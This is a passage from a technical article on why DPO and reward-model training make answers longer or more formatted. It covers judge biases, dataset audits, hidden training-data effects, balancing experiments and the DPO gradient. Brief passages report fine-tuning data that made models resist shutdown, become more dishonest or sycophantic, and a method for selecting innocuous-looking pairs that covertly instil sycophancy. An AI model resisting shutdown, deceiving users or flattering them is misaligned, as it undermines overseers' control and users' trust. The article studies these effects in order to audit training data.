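Claude's score amounts to a net six pairs out of 50. Its standard error could be as large as 0.14, so Claude may have no length preference, but chance probably doesn't explain the gap between Claude and Llama. All five judges still preferred longer answers when the extra length was useful. They chose a complete answer over a truncated version of it 88 to 100% of the time.

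The direction of the bias depends on the judge, so an auditor of AI-labelled data needs to test the judge that produced the labels. Checking only length would also miss the bias towards Markdown, which Gemini and Claude favoured much more strongly than either longer or shorter answers. Two people who looked at 30 of the Markdown pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges, all but GPT-4o, preferred it 73 to 97% of the time.

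### Balanced length, separable style

A dataset can pass a length audit and still have labels that anyone could predict from style. Curci and colleagues studied the Olmo 3 recipe, which takes chosen responses from a larger model and rejected ones from a smaller one. They started with a public dataset, olmo2-1b-prefmix, in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept its prompts and replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models. The table's last column gives the average change in benchmark scores when they trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each version.

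| Source of chosen / rejected responses | Chosen response longer | Median gap in characters | Benchmark change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 55.3% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 4B / 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B / 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B / 9B | 87.0% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B / 1B | 47.7% | 0 | −0.88 |
| OLMo 2 32B / 1B | 43.8% | −8 | −0.44 |

The data from OLMo 2 7B and 1B were the most balanced on length and gave the worst result. The original data, which slightly favored longer responses, gave by far the best result.

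Curci and colleagues then used a simple classifier to tell chosen answers to mathematics problems from rejected ones by their style. It used eleven formatting features, such as bold text, bullet points and a boxed final answer, but not length. On one of the OLMo 2 datasets with little length bias, it scored a randomly picked chosen response above a randomly picked rejected one 83% of the time, and on another dataset, 100%.

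The reason is easy to derive. If the larger model uses a feature with probability $p_c$ and the smaller one uses it independently with probability $p_r$, the chance of guessing the label from that feature is

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't shrink this. Gaps can also cancel across topics. Suppose the larger model uses headings 40 percentage points more often than the smaller one on coding prompts and 40 points less often on an equal number of chat prompts. The accuracy is 50% across the dataset but 70% within each kind of prompt. A model in training can tell code from chat, so audits should look at each kind of prompt separately.

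The link between these style differences and the poor scores is plausible but unproven. Curci and colleagues measured style only on mathematics problems, and they didn't remove the style differences and retrain. The benchmarks also measure ability, not formatting habits. To test the link indirectly, they drew responses from nine models without using a judge, which should make style a less reliable clue. The average gain rose for three of the four models they trained. Gemma 2 2B's gain rose from 0.82 points to 2.00, well short of the 3.83 it gained from the original data.

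### Searching for features nobody listed

An auditor who doesn't know which features to check can use software to find candidates. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran a sparse autoencoder on the chosen and rejected responses in Dolci, a public preference dataset from the Olmo team. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. The researchers grouped features that tended to occur together and measured how much more often each group's features appeared in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.

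They compared these gaps with how Llama 3.1 8B changed when they trained it on Dolci with DPO. The gaps explained 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). For predictions about a particular kind of prompt, the figure was 58%, partly because many of those kinds each made up only about 0.1% of the data. The audit also found that Dolci rewards compliance with some unsafe requests, and the model did score worse on safety after DPO.

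This is good evidence that audits can predict which habits will change. It doesn't show how much of the change comes from the loss, because $R^2$ measures how closely the predicted and actual changes follow a straight line, whatever its slope. If the loss had magnified every lean tenfold, $R^2$ could still be 0.9. An effect that moved all the feature groups by the same amount would also leave $R^2$ unchanged.

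### Quirks from small or earlier parts of the data

Averages over a dataset can hide a pattern that is strong in a small part of it. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in the supervised fine-tuning and DPO data for 5% of prompts, and the trained models displayed them. If a trait decides the label in 5% of pairs and is unrelated to it in the rest, someone guessing labels from the trait alone would be right 52.5% of the time, which an auditor could dismiss as negligible.

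Much smaller patterns can matter in supervised fine-tuning. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd habits of the open model Tülu 3 to its training data, all of which is public. Only 220 of about 940,000 fine-tuning prompts taught the model that the research institute Ai2 had made it, yet it sometimes told users that Ai2 had made other companies' models too.

One tracing method works backwards from an unwanted answer. A language model first describes every training prompt and response in short phrases. The method then finds the 1,000 response descriptions most similar to the unwanted behaviour and counts the features their prompts share. Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded requests with code that nobody had asked for, and the method found formal wording in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 matches. One such formal word, "elucidate", appears about 2,000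 times in the fine-tuning data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset.

A match of this kind is only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models on altered data. About 250 training examples corrected questions that assumed something false about an invention, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 had learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the corrections made these errors rarer, as did adding examples that confirmed true claims. In another test, they deleted the phrase "I hope it is correct" from answers to two-part math problems, and the retrained model never used it.

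These habits came from supervised fine-tuning, so an audit of the preference pairs alone would miss their source. Murray and colleagues also measured several habits before and after DPO and found that some grew and some shrank, but they generally did not disappear. The audit should include the fine-tuning data because a habit introduced there can grow during DPO on clean pairs and look like a product of the loss.

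### Effects that readers of the data cannot predict

Reading a dataset doesn't always reveal how it will change a model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned models on examples that made them favour pandas, Ronald Reagan, the United Kingdom or New York City, even though people and language models had screened out any visible connection to those subjects. Neither a keyword search nor a GPT-4o reader detected the bias in the examples.

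Wang and colleagues' own method predicts the effect without training. It averages the model's internal activity over the training examples, adds a multiple of that average to the untrained model's activity while it answers test questions, and counts how often the favoured subject comes up. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

| Favoured subject | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
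| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method got the direction right in three cases, badly underestimated the effect for Reagan, and got New York City wrong. Wang and colleagues also chose the best result from a range of multipliers, which may make the predictions look more accurate than they would be in practice. A control run showed that the drop for New York was not specific to the biased examples, because fine-tuning on ordinary data without the hidden bias cut mentions of the city to 0.8%.

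*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that found 6,575 more datasets like these, each with about 150 examples. A model fine-tuned on one of them, which contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Most of the datasets (72%) had their effect on all five other models tested, which suggests that the effects come from the data more than from one particular starting model.

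In a test with 64 of the datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers tried to pick a behaviour that each dataset would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, partly because it often answered that the model would resist shutdown, which was correct for two-thirds of the datasets. When only the behaviour that the search had targeted counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, while random guessing would have scored 12.5%.

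The search favoured datasets that were hard to predict, so these scores don't show how common such effects are in ordinary data. Some of the effects also failed to reappear when Ye and colleagues retrained on the same data. But unexpected effects do occur in practice. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out after release to have made the model more dishonest.

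All of these results come from supervised fine-tuning, but preference pairs can carry hidden signals too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a selection method that starts with an instruction $s$, such as one telling a model to be extremely sycophantic. It scores each pair by how much the instruction increases a model's preference for the chosen response:

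$$w = \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x, s)}{p(y_l \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The pairs with the highest scores look unrelated to sycophancy, but DPO on them makes a model more sycophantic than DPO on randomly selected pairs does. The effect also appears in models other than the one that scored the pairs. The paper's detection method can use the selected pairs to infer instructions that describe the hidden trait, so an audit that uses a model's probabilities may find what a reader misses.

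An auditor who read these pairs and found nothing about sycophancy might wrongly blame the loss when sycophancy grew under DPO. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses would test that conclusion. The swap reverses the sign of every score, so sycophancy should weaken if the data are responsible.

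## Change the preference pairs and keep the loss fixed

An audit can suggest that the labels cause a quirk. Testing this takes another training run, with different preference pairs but the same loss, $\beta$, starting model and number of steps. Changing only one property of the data is hard, because most edits to a preference dataset also change its topics, quality or size.

### Ways to build the pairs

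| Method | Effect on the length signal | What else can change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the pairs in which the longer answer won, or only those in which it lost | Length predicts every label | Topics, quality of the chosen answers, dataset size |
| Drop pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often at every size of gap | Labels no longer favour length overall | Topics, dataset size |
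| Use only pairs of equal length | No label can express a preference about length | Topics, dataset size, and the length gaps that the loss acts on |
| Rewrite one answer to be longer or shorter | The gap changes while the content stays roughly the same | Phrasing and other traces of the rewriter |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers | The lean reverses | Every other preference reverses too, including the one for quality |
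| Always label the shorter answer as chosen | Length decides every label | The labels lose their direct information about quality |

Filtering changes the topics because some questions call for longer answers than others. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo et al., 2025) contrasts requests to "explain to me like I'm five", where people tend to want detail, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, where they want a direct reply. A subset in which the shorter answer always wins will probably contain more questions like the one about garlic.

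Filtering can also change the quality of the chosen responses, which matters a great deal for DPO. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) kept the rejected responses fixed and improved the chosen ones, and the tuned model consistently got better. When they kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, the results barely changed. Two subsets whose chosen responses differ in quality can therefore produce different models even if length has no effect. Dataset size is easier to control for, since an experimenter can train a control model on a random subset of the same size.

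Using equal-length pairs removes any preference for length from the data, but it also removes the length gaps that, on some accounts, make DPO's sum over tokens favour longer answers. If a model trained on such pairs stops growing wordier, the data and the loss remain equally good explanations for the original wordiness. A better test uses pairs with unequal lengths and labels that are independent of the length gap.

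Rewriting responses keeps the prompts the same. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee train reward models on response pairs generated to separate content quality from verbosity. As in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, the rewrites may change more than length, and they may be unlike anything the starting model would write.

Swapping the labels keeps every prompt and every response. A result from Pan and colleagues helps to predict what it does. Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones come independently from $\pi_l$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

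$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is 1.1 times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones gains a factor of $1.1^{10}$, about 2.6. Swapping the labels inverts the ratio, so the factor becomes about 0.39. This happens to good answers as well as long ones, so a model trained on swapped labels usually gets worse. Swapping a random half of the pairs makes the chosen and rejected distributions equal, so the optimal policy is the reference model. If answers still grew longer, the cause would have to be the path training took, or responses outside the data, which the loss barely constrains.

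Labelling by length alone is a useful positive control. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) samples two answers to each question and always labels the shorter one as preferred, even if it is wrong. If answers didn't get shorter under such labels, the training setup would be too weak to reveal any data effect.

### Two one-sided subsets of UltraFeedback

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative published experiment for DPO, which changes both the data and the loss. They took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one where the chosen response was always longer than the rejected one and one where it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT, the 13B Tülu 2 model before DPO, on each subset and on the full dataset of about 61,000 pairs.

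They did this with DPO and with SamPO, their modified version. SamPO randomly samples the same number of tokens from both responses before summing the log-ratios, so a longer response doesn't contribute more terms to the sum. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks. The starting model scored 49.69.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
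| Chosen response always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| All pairs | 51.97 | 52.81 |

The choice of subset moves the score by 10.40 points under DPO but only 1.02 under SamPO. The interaction is the difference between these, 9.38 points, or about 90% of the effect under DPO. Changing the loss moves the score by only 0.24 points on the pairs with longer chosen responses, but by 9.14 points on the pairs with shorter ones. A researcher who trained only with DPO would have blamed the data for the low score, and one who compared the losses only on the pairs with longer chosen responses would have concluded that the loss didn't matter.

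The IFEval benchmark, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as writing more than 400 words, accounts for 6.4 points of the 10.4-point drop. The DPO model trained on longer chosen responses scored 37.89 on it, and the one trained on shorter chosen responses scored 6.00. On the other four benchmarks, the average gap is 5.0 points under DPO and 0.3 under SamPO, so the interaction doesn't depend on IFEval.

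Overly short answers are unlikely to explain all of the low-scoring model's failures. They would explain some on IFEval, and perhaps the fall from 41.24 to 34.50 on school mathematics problems, where a model needs room to show its working. But the score also fell from 38.68 to 30.48 on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can recognise true statements and doesn't require long answers.

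The published results are not enough to check this. Lu and colleagues report answer lengths for models trained on the full datasets, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives them for models trained on the two subsets. Their experiment shows an interaction in accuracy, but we don't know whether there is a similar one in length.

Length predicts every label in both subsets, which makes them far more extreme than ordinary preference data. When the longer response always wins, a model can keep lowering the DPO loss by raising its implicit reward for length, because doing so never increases the loss on any pair. When the shorter response always wins, the model can do the same by rewarding brevity. These runs therefore don't show what DPO does when the labels favor neither length, or when they favor one slightly, as in a typical dataset.

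Each cell also has only one training seed. Lu and colleagues report two scores for this starting model after DPO on all of UltraFeedback, 51.97 and 52.80, without explaining the difference. If runs commonly vary by 0.8 points, the 1.02-point effect of the data under SamPO could be noise, but the 10.40-point effect under DPO is much too large to be noise.

The interaction might involve some property other than length, since the subsets could also differ in topic and quality. But both losses used the same pairs, so poor chosen answers alone should have hurt SamPO as well. SamPO also uses fewer tokens from each pair, so it might just train the model more weakly. The results on the full dataset suggest otherwise, since SamPO improved on the starting model by 3.12 points and DPO by 2.28. Lu and colleagues' preferred explanation, that DPO misjudges rewards when the two answers differ in length,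 therefore remains plausible.

### Balancing the data behind a reward model

We have to turn from DPO to training with a reward model for an experiment that balances the labels and measures length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains answers from Stack Exchange, with upvotes deciding which one counts as chosen. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote the two responses under different instructions, such as a request to be unhelpful for the rejected one. Always guessing that the longer response won would be right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD.

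To balance a dataset, they grouped pairs by length gap in bins of 10 tokens. If, for example, the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they randomly dropped pairs of the first kind until the counts matched. This is stricter than matching the overall win counts, but it can still miss length preferences that cancel out across different kinds of prompt. It also discards data. If the longer response is chosen in 59.6% of the pairs, at most about 81% of the pairs can remain.

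They trained Llama 7B reward models on the original and balanced data. They then tuned language models against these rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning method related to GRPO. The correlation in the table is between reward and length across eight answers to the same prompt.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
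| Reward model accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Answer length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After PPO, original data | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| After PPO, balanced data | Not reported | 148 | 82 |

On Stack, PPO made answers longer with the original data and shorter with the balanced data. The lengthening therefore came from the data in this setting, and PPO doesn't always lengthen answers by itself. The true difference may be larger than measured, because a 256-token cap kept the answers from growing further.

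The RLCD result shows why a failed intervention on the data doesn't necessarily implicate PPO. Balancing removed only about a third of the growth in length. The reward model trained on balanced data still gave longer answers higher scores, almost as consistently as before, even though the labels were neutral by the experimenters' measure.

To find the reason, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair. For most pairs, its confidence stayed near zero. Its confident rankings, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response. Singhal and colleagues suggest that reward models learn poorly from most preference pairs and rely too much on a small number of easy ones in which length predicts the label. The amount of length imbalance in the data does not reliably predict this problem. WebGPT had the smallest imbalance of the three datasets,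 but the reward model trained on it had the strongest correlation with length.

Measuring the reward model after balancing would catch a case like RLCD, but that check is limited too. In another intervention, Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which a rejected answer to the right prompt was labeled better than a chosen answer to a different prompt. On RLCD this lowered the reward's correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.43, yet the tuned model's answers averaged 112 tokens, up from 94 with the original data. As Lamparth and colleagues would expect, the correlation measured on one set of answers did not predict the effect of optimization.

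### What balancing costs

Bu and colleagues applied the same balancing method to WebGPT, using Vicuna-7B as the base model. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.51 to −0.11, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%. Its error rate fell from 64.2% to 37.2% on pairs where the shorter answer had won, but rose from 19.5% to 44.3% on the remaining pairs.

Bu and colleagues call those remaining pairs "length-sensitive" and argue that balancing removed a legitimate preference for detail. The error rates are weak evidence for this, because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs only by which answer won, not by whether the question needed a long answer. A reward model that stops favouring length will tend to make more mistakes on pairs that the longer answer won, regardless of why it won.

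The tuned models' answers give better evidence that balancing can make answers worse. Average length was 198 tokens before PPO, 261 after PPO with the ordinary reward model and 125 with the balanced one. GPT-4o preferred the balanced version's answers in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary version's in 45%, and the rest were ties. GPT-4o showed almost no preference for padded answers in Soumik's tests, so the shorter answers may well have left out something useful. On Stack, by contrast, Singhal and colleagues found that simulated raters preferred the balanced version's answers 57% of the time. How much balancing harms the answers seems to depend on how useful the extra length was.

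The loss of accuracy complicates the diagnosis because it adds a second difference between the runs. A reward model that is right 52.6% of the time, like the balanced one for WebGPT, provides little useful training signal. If a model tuned with it stopped growing wordier, it may have stopped learning much of anything. Checking that the balanced run still improves the model in some other respect helps rule this out.

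A reward model that is neutral on one kind of text may not be neutral on another, either. Bu and colleagues trained a reward model on balanced WebGPT data, and its scores had a correlation with length of −0.11 on WebGPT answers but 0.32 on conversations from Anthropic's HH dataset. An experimenter who balances one dataset and then tests the tuned model on different prompts could mistake this remaining preference for length for an effect of the algorithm.

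### DPO on partly balanced pairs

No published study appears to have trained a model with DPO on labels fully independent of length and then measured the length of its answers. Singhal and colleagues ran DPO only on their original, unbalanced data. Geng and colleagues matched their neutral pairs on headings, not length.

In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (November 2026), Nishida and Ishiguro balanced one part of the length signal. They trained Qwen3-VL models to describe photographs within a requested word range and at a requested level of vocabulary and syntax. They used supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO on pairs that each model had generated. In each pair, the chosen description met every requirement and the rejected one broke exactly one. Of the descriptions rejected for length, half were too short and half were too long.

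When tested with new word ranges, the 32-billion-parameter model exceeded the requested range in 628 of 800 descriptions before DPO and 661 after it. The original model had exceeded the range 744 times before any training on the task, so most of the problem came from the starting model. Because the data were balanced, the increase of 33 after DPO could come from the loss, but it could also be variation between seeds, which a single DPO run can't measure.

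The pairs were also split unequally between simple and complex syntax, and complex sentences tend to be longer. In a related experiment, a different choice of pairs changed the balance of both vocabulary and length. Nishida and Ishiguro note that they haven't isolated these factors. Equal counts also don't make the gaps equal. If the range is 10 to 14 words, a description can be at most ten words too short but far more than ten too long.

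Another approach keeps the responses but edits the prompt to change which one wins. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) starts with 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, and adds copies with word limits in the prompts. When a limit falls between the lengths of the two responses, the shorter one wins, even if raters preferred the longer one. This switched the winner in more than a thousand pairs. The experimenters trained Llama models with the ordinary DPO loss on either the original pairs alone or the original and added pairs together.

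On test prompts with a word limit, the added pairs had a strong effect. The base version of Llama 2 70B broke the limit 65.8% of the time after ordinary DPO and 7.1% of the time with the added pairs, and its average answer fell from 216 words to 151. On prompts without a limit, the results were mixed:

| Model | Original pairs | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 211 words | 220 words |
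| Llama 2 70B Chat | 218 words | 242 words |
| Llama 3 8B | 188 words | 158 words |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 308 words | 285 words |

The results with word limits are good evidence that changing a DPO model's labels changes the length of its answers. The results without word limits can't show what neutral labels would do, because those prompts kept their original labels and the model could learn to write briefly just for prompts that ask for it. The added pairs also nearly tripled the size of the dataset.

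A direct test could use the HH data on which Park and colleagues saw answers double in length. An experimenter would balance the length gaps between preferred and rejected answers within each kind of prompt, then train the same model with the same loss on the balanced pairs and on an equally large random sample of the original pairs. Comparing token counts across several seeds for each dataset would show how much of the doubling remains when preferred answers no longer tend to be longer.

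## Work out what the DPO loss does to response length

A researcher can use the formula for the DPO loss to narrow the possible explanations for longer answers, even without running DPO on length-neutral labels. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of every training update for any set of pairs.

### The gradient step by step

For one preference pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m = \beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)$ is the margin. Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$, so we need the gradient with respect to $\theta$, written $\nabla_\theta$.

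The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Raising the margin always lowers the loss, but by less and less as the margin grows. The reference model doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of the margin contains only the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta m = \beta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and so is the gradient of that log-probability. Multiplying the two derivatives gives

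$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\right],$$

where each token's probability takes the prompt and the earlier tokens as given. Training moves against the gradient, which favours the chosen response's tokens and disfavours the rejected one's, both with the same weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.73 at a margin of −1.

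Rafailov and colleagues describe this weight as higher when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. A model they trained without it broke down, and one of its summaries repeated the word "when" over and over. The sign of the weight is easy to get wrong. The main text of the paper has it right, but an appendix swaps the chosen and rejected rewards, which would make the weight grow with the margin.

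Length affects this formula through both the margin, which sums log-ratios over each response's tokens, and the bracket, where the longer response contributes more terms. At the first training step, length can matter only through the bracket. The policy still equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight factor of 0.5, regardless of length.

More terms usually mean a larger update, but not in proportion to length. *3D-Properties*, a 2024 analysis of DPO, finds that the gradient on a chosen token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability, is proportional to one minus the token's probability. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, measured token probabilities by position in 1,000 responses and found that they rise along the response, up to about 0.9. A token at 0.9 has a fifth of the logit gradient of a token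 at 0.5, so the last part of a long response adds relatively little to the update.

### From token gradients to longer answers

Response length depends on when the model produces the end-of-response token, so a large update doesn't necessarily make answers longer. A simplified calculation shows how DPO affects the timing of that token. The calculation follows from the formulas and is not a published result.

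Suppose a model stops at each token with the same probability $p$, so its average length is $1/p$. Let $s$ be the logit of $p$. A response of $|y|$ tokens contains $|y|-1$ decisions to continue and one to stop, which together contribute $(|y|-1)\log(1-p) + \log p$ to its log-probability. The derivative of this with respect to $s$ is $1 - p\,|y|$. Write $d = |y_w| - |y_l|$ for the length gap. Subtracting the rejected response's derivative from the chosen one's leaves $-p\,d$, so one update changes $s$ by an amount proportional to

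$$-\,\beta\,p\,\sigma(-m)\,d.$$

A lower $s$ means longer answers, so a pair with a longer chosen response lengthens answers and a pair with a longer rejected response shortens them, each in proportion to the length gap. Over a whole dataset, the push towards longer answers is the average of $\sigma(-m)\,d$. At the first step, this is half the average gap. If the labels are independent of length, the average gap is zero, so summing over tokens gives DPO no initial push towards longer answers.

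Later the margins move away from zero. If the average log-ratio per token is $a$ in both responses, the margin is $\beta a d$. For small margins $\sigma(-m) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{m}{4}$, so

$$\text{average of } \sigma(-m)\,d \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average}(d) \;-\; \tfrac{\beta a}{4}\,\text{average}(d^2).$$

The first term comes from the labels. The second remains even when the labels are neutral, so it could be an effect of the loss itself. It lengthens answers if the tokens in the pairs have lost probability during training ($a < 0$) and shortens them if the tokens have gained probability. Both terms are zero when the two responses are equally long.

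Of Park and colleagues' two datasets, the second term could matter on HH but probably not on TL;DR. If the two lengths in each pair were independent, the lengths they report would imply an average $d^2$ of about 10,900 on HH and 380 on TL;DR. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second term would equal the first on HH once $a$ reached −0.007, a 0.7% drop in each token's probability. On TL;DR, $a$ would have to reach −0.14, a 13% drop. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar in length, so the true thresholds are probably further from zero. Even so, the DPO loss is a much more plausible cause on HH, where the lengths vary so widely.

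By the same calculation, DPO only weakly resists a change in length. Suppose the average length doubles from 200 tokens to 400 because the model stops half as often. Each additional token then adds only about 0.0025 to a response's log-ratio. For two responses 200 tokens apart, the margin changes by 0.05 and the weight factor moves from 0.50 to 0.49 or 0.51. On neutral pairs with that gap, the average loss rises from 0.6931 to 0.6935. A small push from another source could therefore lengthen answers a great deal before the loss counteracted it.

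In a real model, when an answer stops depends on its content, and the parameters that control stopping also control the rest of the output. So the calculation can tell you whether the loss pushes answers to be longer or shorter, but it can't predict how long they will become.

### An example with 300 and 100 tokens

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and every token in a preference pair has a log-ratio of +0.02. If one response has 300 tokens and the other has 100, their log-ratios sum to 6 and 2. The margin is then $0.1 \times (6 - 2) = 0.4$ if the longer response is chosen and −0.4 if the shorter one is.

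| Log-ratio of each token | Margin, longer chosen | Weight factor, longer chosen | Margin, shorter chosen | Weight factor, shorter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | +0.4 | 0.40 | −0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.02 | −0.4 | 0.60 | +0.4 | 0.40 |

If half the pairs are of each kind, the updates favour shorter answers when the tokens have gained probability and longer answers when they have lost it. The loss formula alone doesn't determine whether probabilities rise or fall in training. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, for reasons that need separate tests, so the bottom row may be the more common case. These figures are also calculated, not taken from published measurements.

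The example gives both responses the same log-ratio per token, which is artificial because DPO trains the chosen one to have the higher implicit reward. Suppose instead that chosen tokens average −0.01 and rejected tokens −0.03. If the longer response is chosen, both totals are −3, the margin is zero and the weight factor is 0.50. If the shorter one is chosen, the margin is 0.8 and the weight factor is 0.31. Pairs with longer chosen responses still get more weight, because the tokens have lost probability on average.

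It also matters where in a response the changes occur. Shao and colleagues compared three models before and after DPO and found that their token predictions changed most near the start of a response. If every response has log-ratios of −0.02 on its first 100 tokens and zero after that, each response totals −2, so unequal lengths have no effect on the margin and every pair gets a weight factor of 0.50.

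The gradient still depends on length when the loss averages over tokens instead of summing. *Limite 1B* uses such an average with $\beta = 5$, which multiplies each token's gradient by $5/|y|$ before the weight factor. This multiplier is 0.017 in the 300-token response and 0.05 in the 100-token response. A comparison with ordinary DPO therefore varies both the effective $\beta$ and the treatment of length, as Huang and colleagues point out about their own length-normalized variant.

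### Do overestimated rewards drive the updates?

Lu and colleagues argue that the sum over tokens makes DPO overestimate the reward when the chosen response is longer than the rejected one and underestimate it when the chosen response is shorter. They say the overestimated rewards contribute more to the updates, so the model learns from long chosen responses and neglects short ones.

The first part holds only if the log-ratios are positive on average. With negative log-ratios, a longer chosen response has a lower margin. The second part conflicts with the gradient, because a larger margin lowers the weight. In the top row of the table, the pair with the overestimated reward has a weight factor of 0.40 and the other has 0.60.

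Other analyses of DPO agree on this point. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) finds stronger updates for pairs with low margins. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes a gradient that weakens as training increases the policy's preference for the chosen response. Lu and colleagues' own equation also gives the weight as $\sigma(-m)$. They thank a reader for correcting an error in that equation in an earlier draft, but they still write that large rewards drive the updates.

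They also argue, correctly, that a longer chosen response contributes more token gradients. But a longer rejected response does too, with the opposite sign, so on neutral labels the two effects on stopping cancel at the start of training.

The loss could still favour long answers, as Lu and colleagues claim, but by the reverse of the mechanism they propose. If tokens lose probability during training, pairs with longer chosen responses get *under*estimated rewards and larger weights, as in the bottom row.

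Lu and colleagues also trained on pairs whose chosen response was always shorter, and DPO's benchmark scores collapsed. They attribute this to underestimated rewards, but the same correction suggests a different explanation. If the margins on those training pairs were low, DPO gave the pairs high weights, so the collapse would have come from too much pressure to separate the responses rather than too little.

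### Derivatives with respect to probabilities

A different argument for length bias comes from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, who introduced a modified loss called LD-DPO. They treat the probabilities of the two responses as the variables and differentiate the loss with respect to each. In the notation used here, their results are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w)} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}.$$

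The DPO loss's derivative with respect to the probability of the chosen response, $y_w$, is $\pi_\theta(y_l)/\pi_\theta(y_w)$ times the size of its derivative with respect to the probability of the rejected response, $y_l$. Every additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so longer responses usually have much lower probabilities and much larger derivatives. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO mainly changes the probability of the longer response, raising it if that response was chosen and lowering it if it was rejected. In their view, lowering it doesn't lead the model to prefer the shorter response. Together, these effects would make answers longer.

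However, training doesn't adjust the probabilities of whole responses directly. It adjusts $\theta$, and the chain rule supplies the missing factor. Since $\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the chosen response contributes

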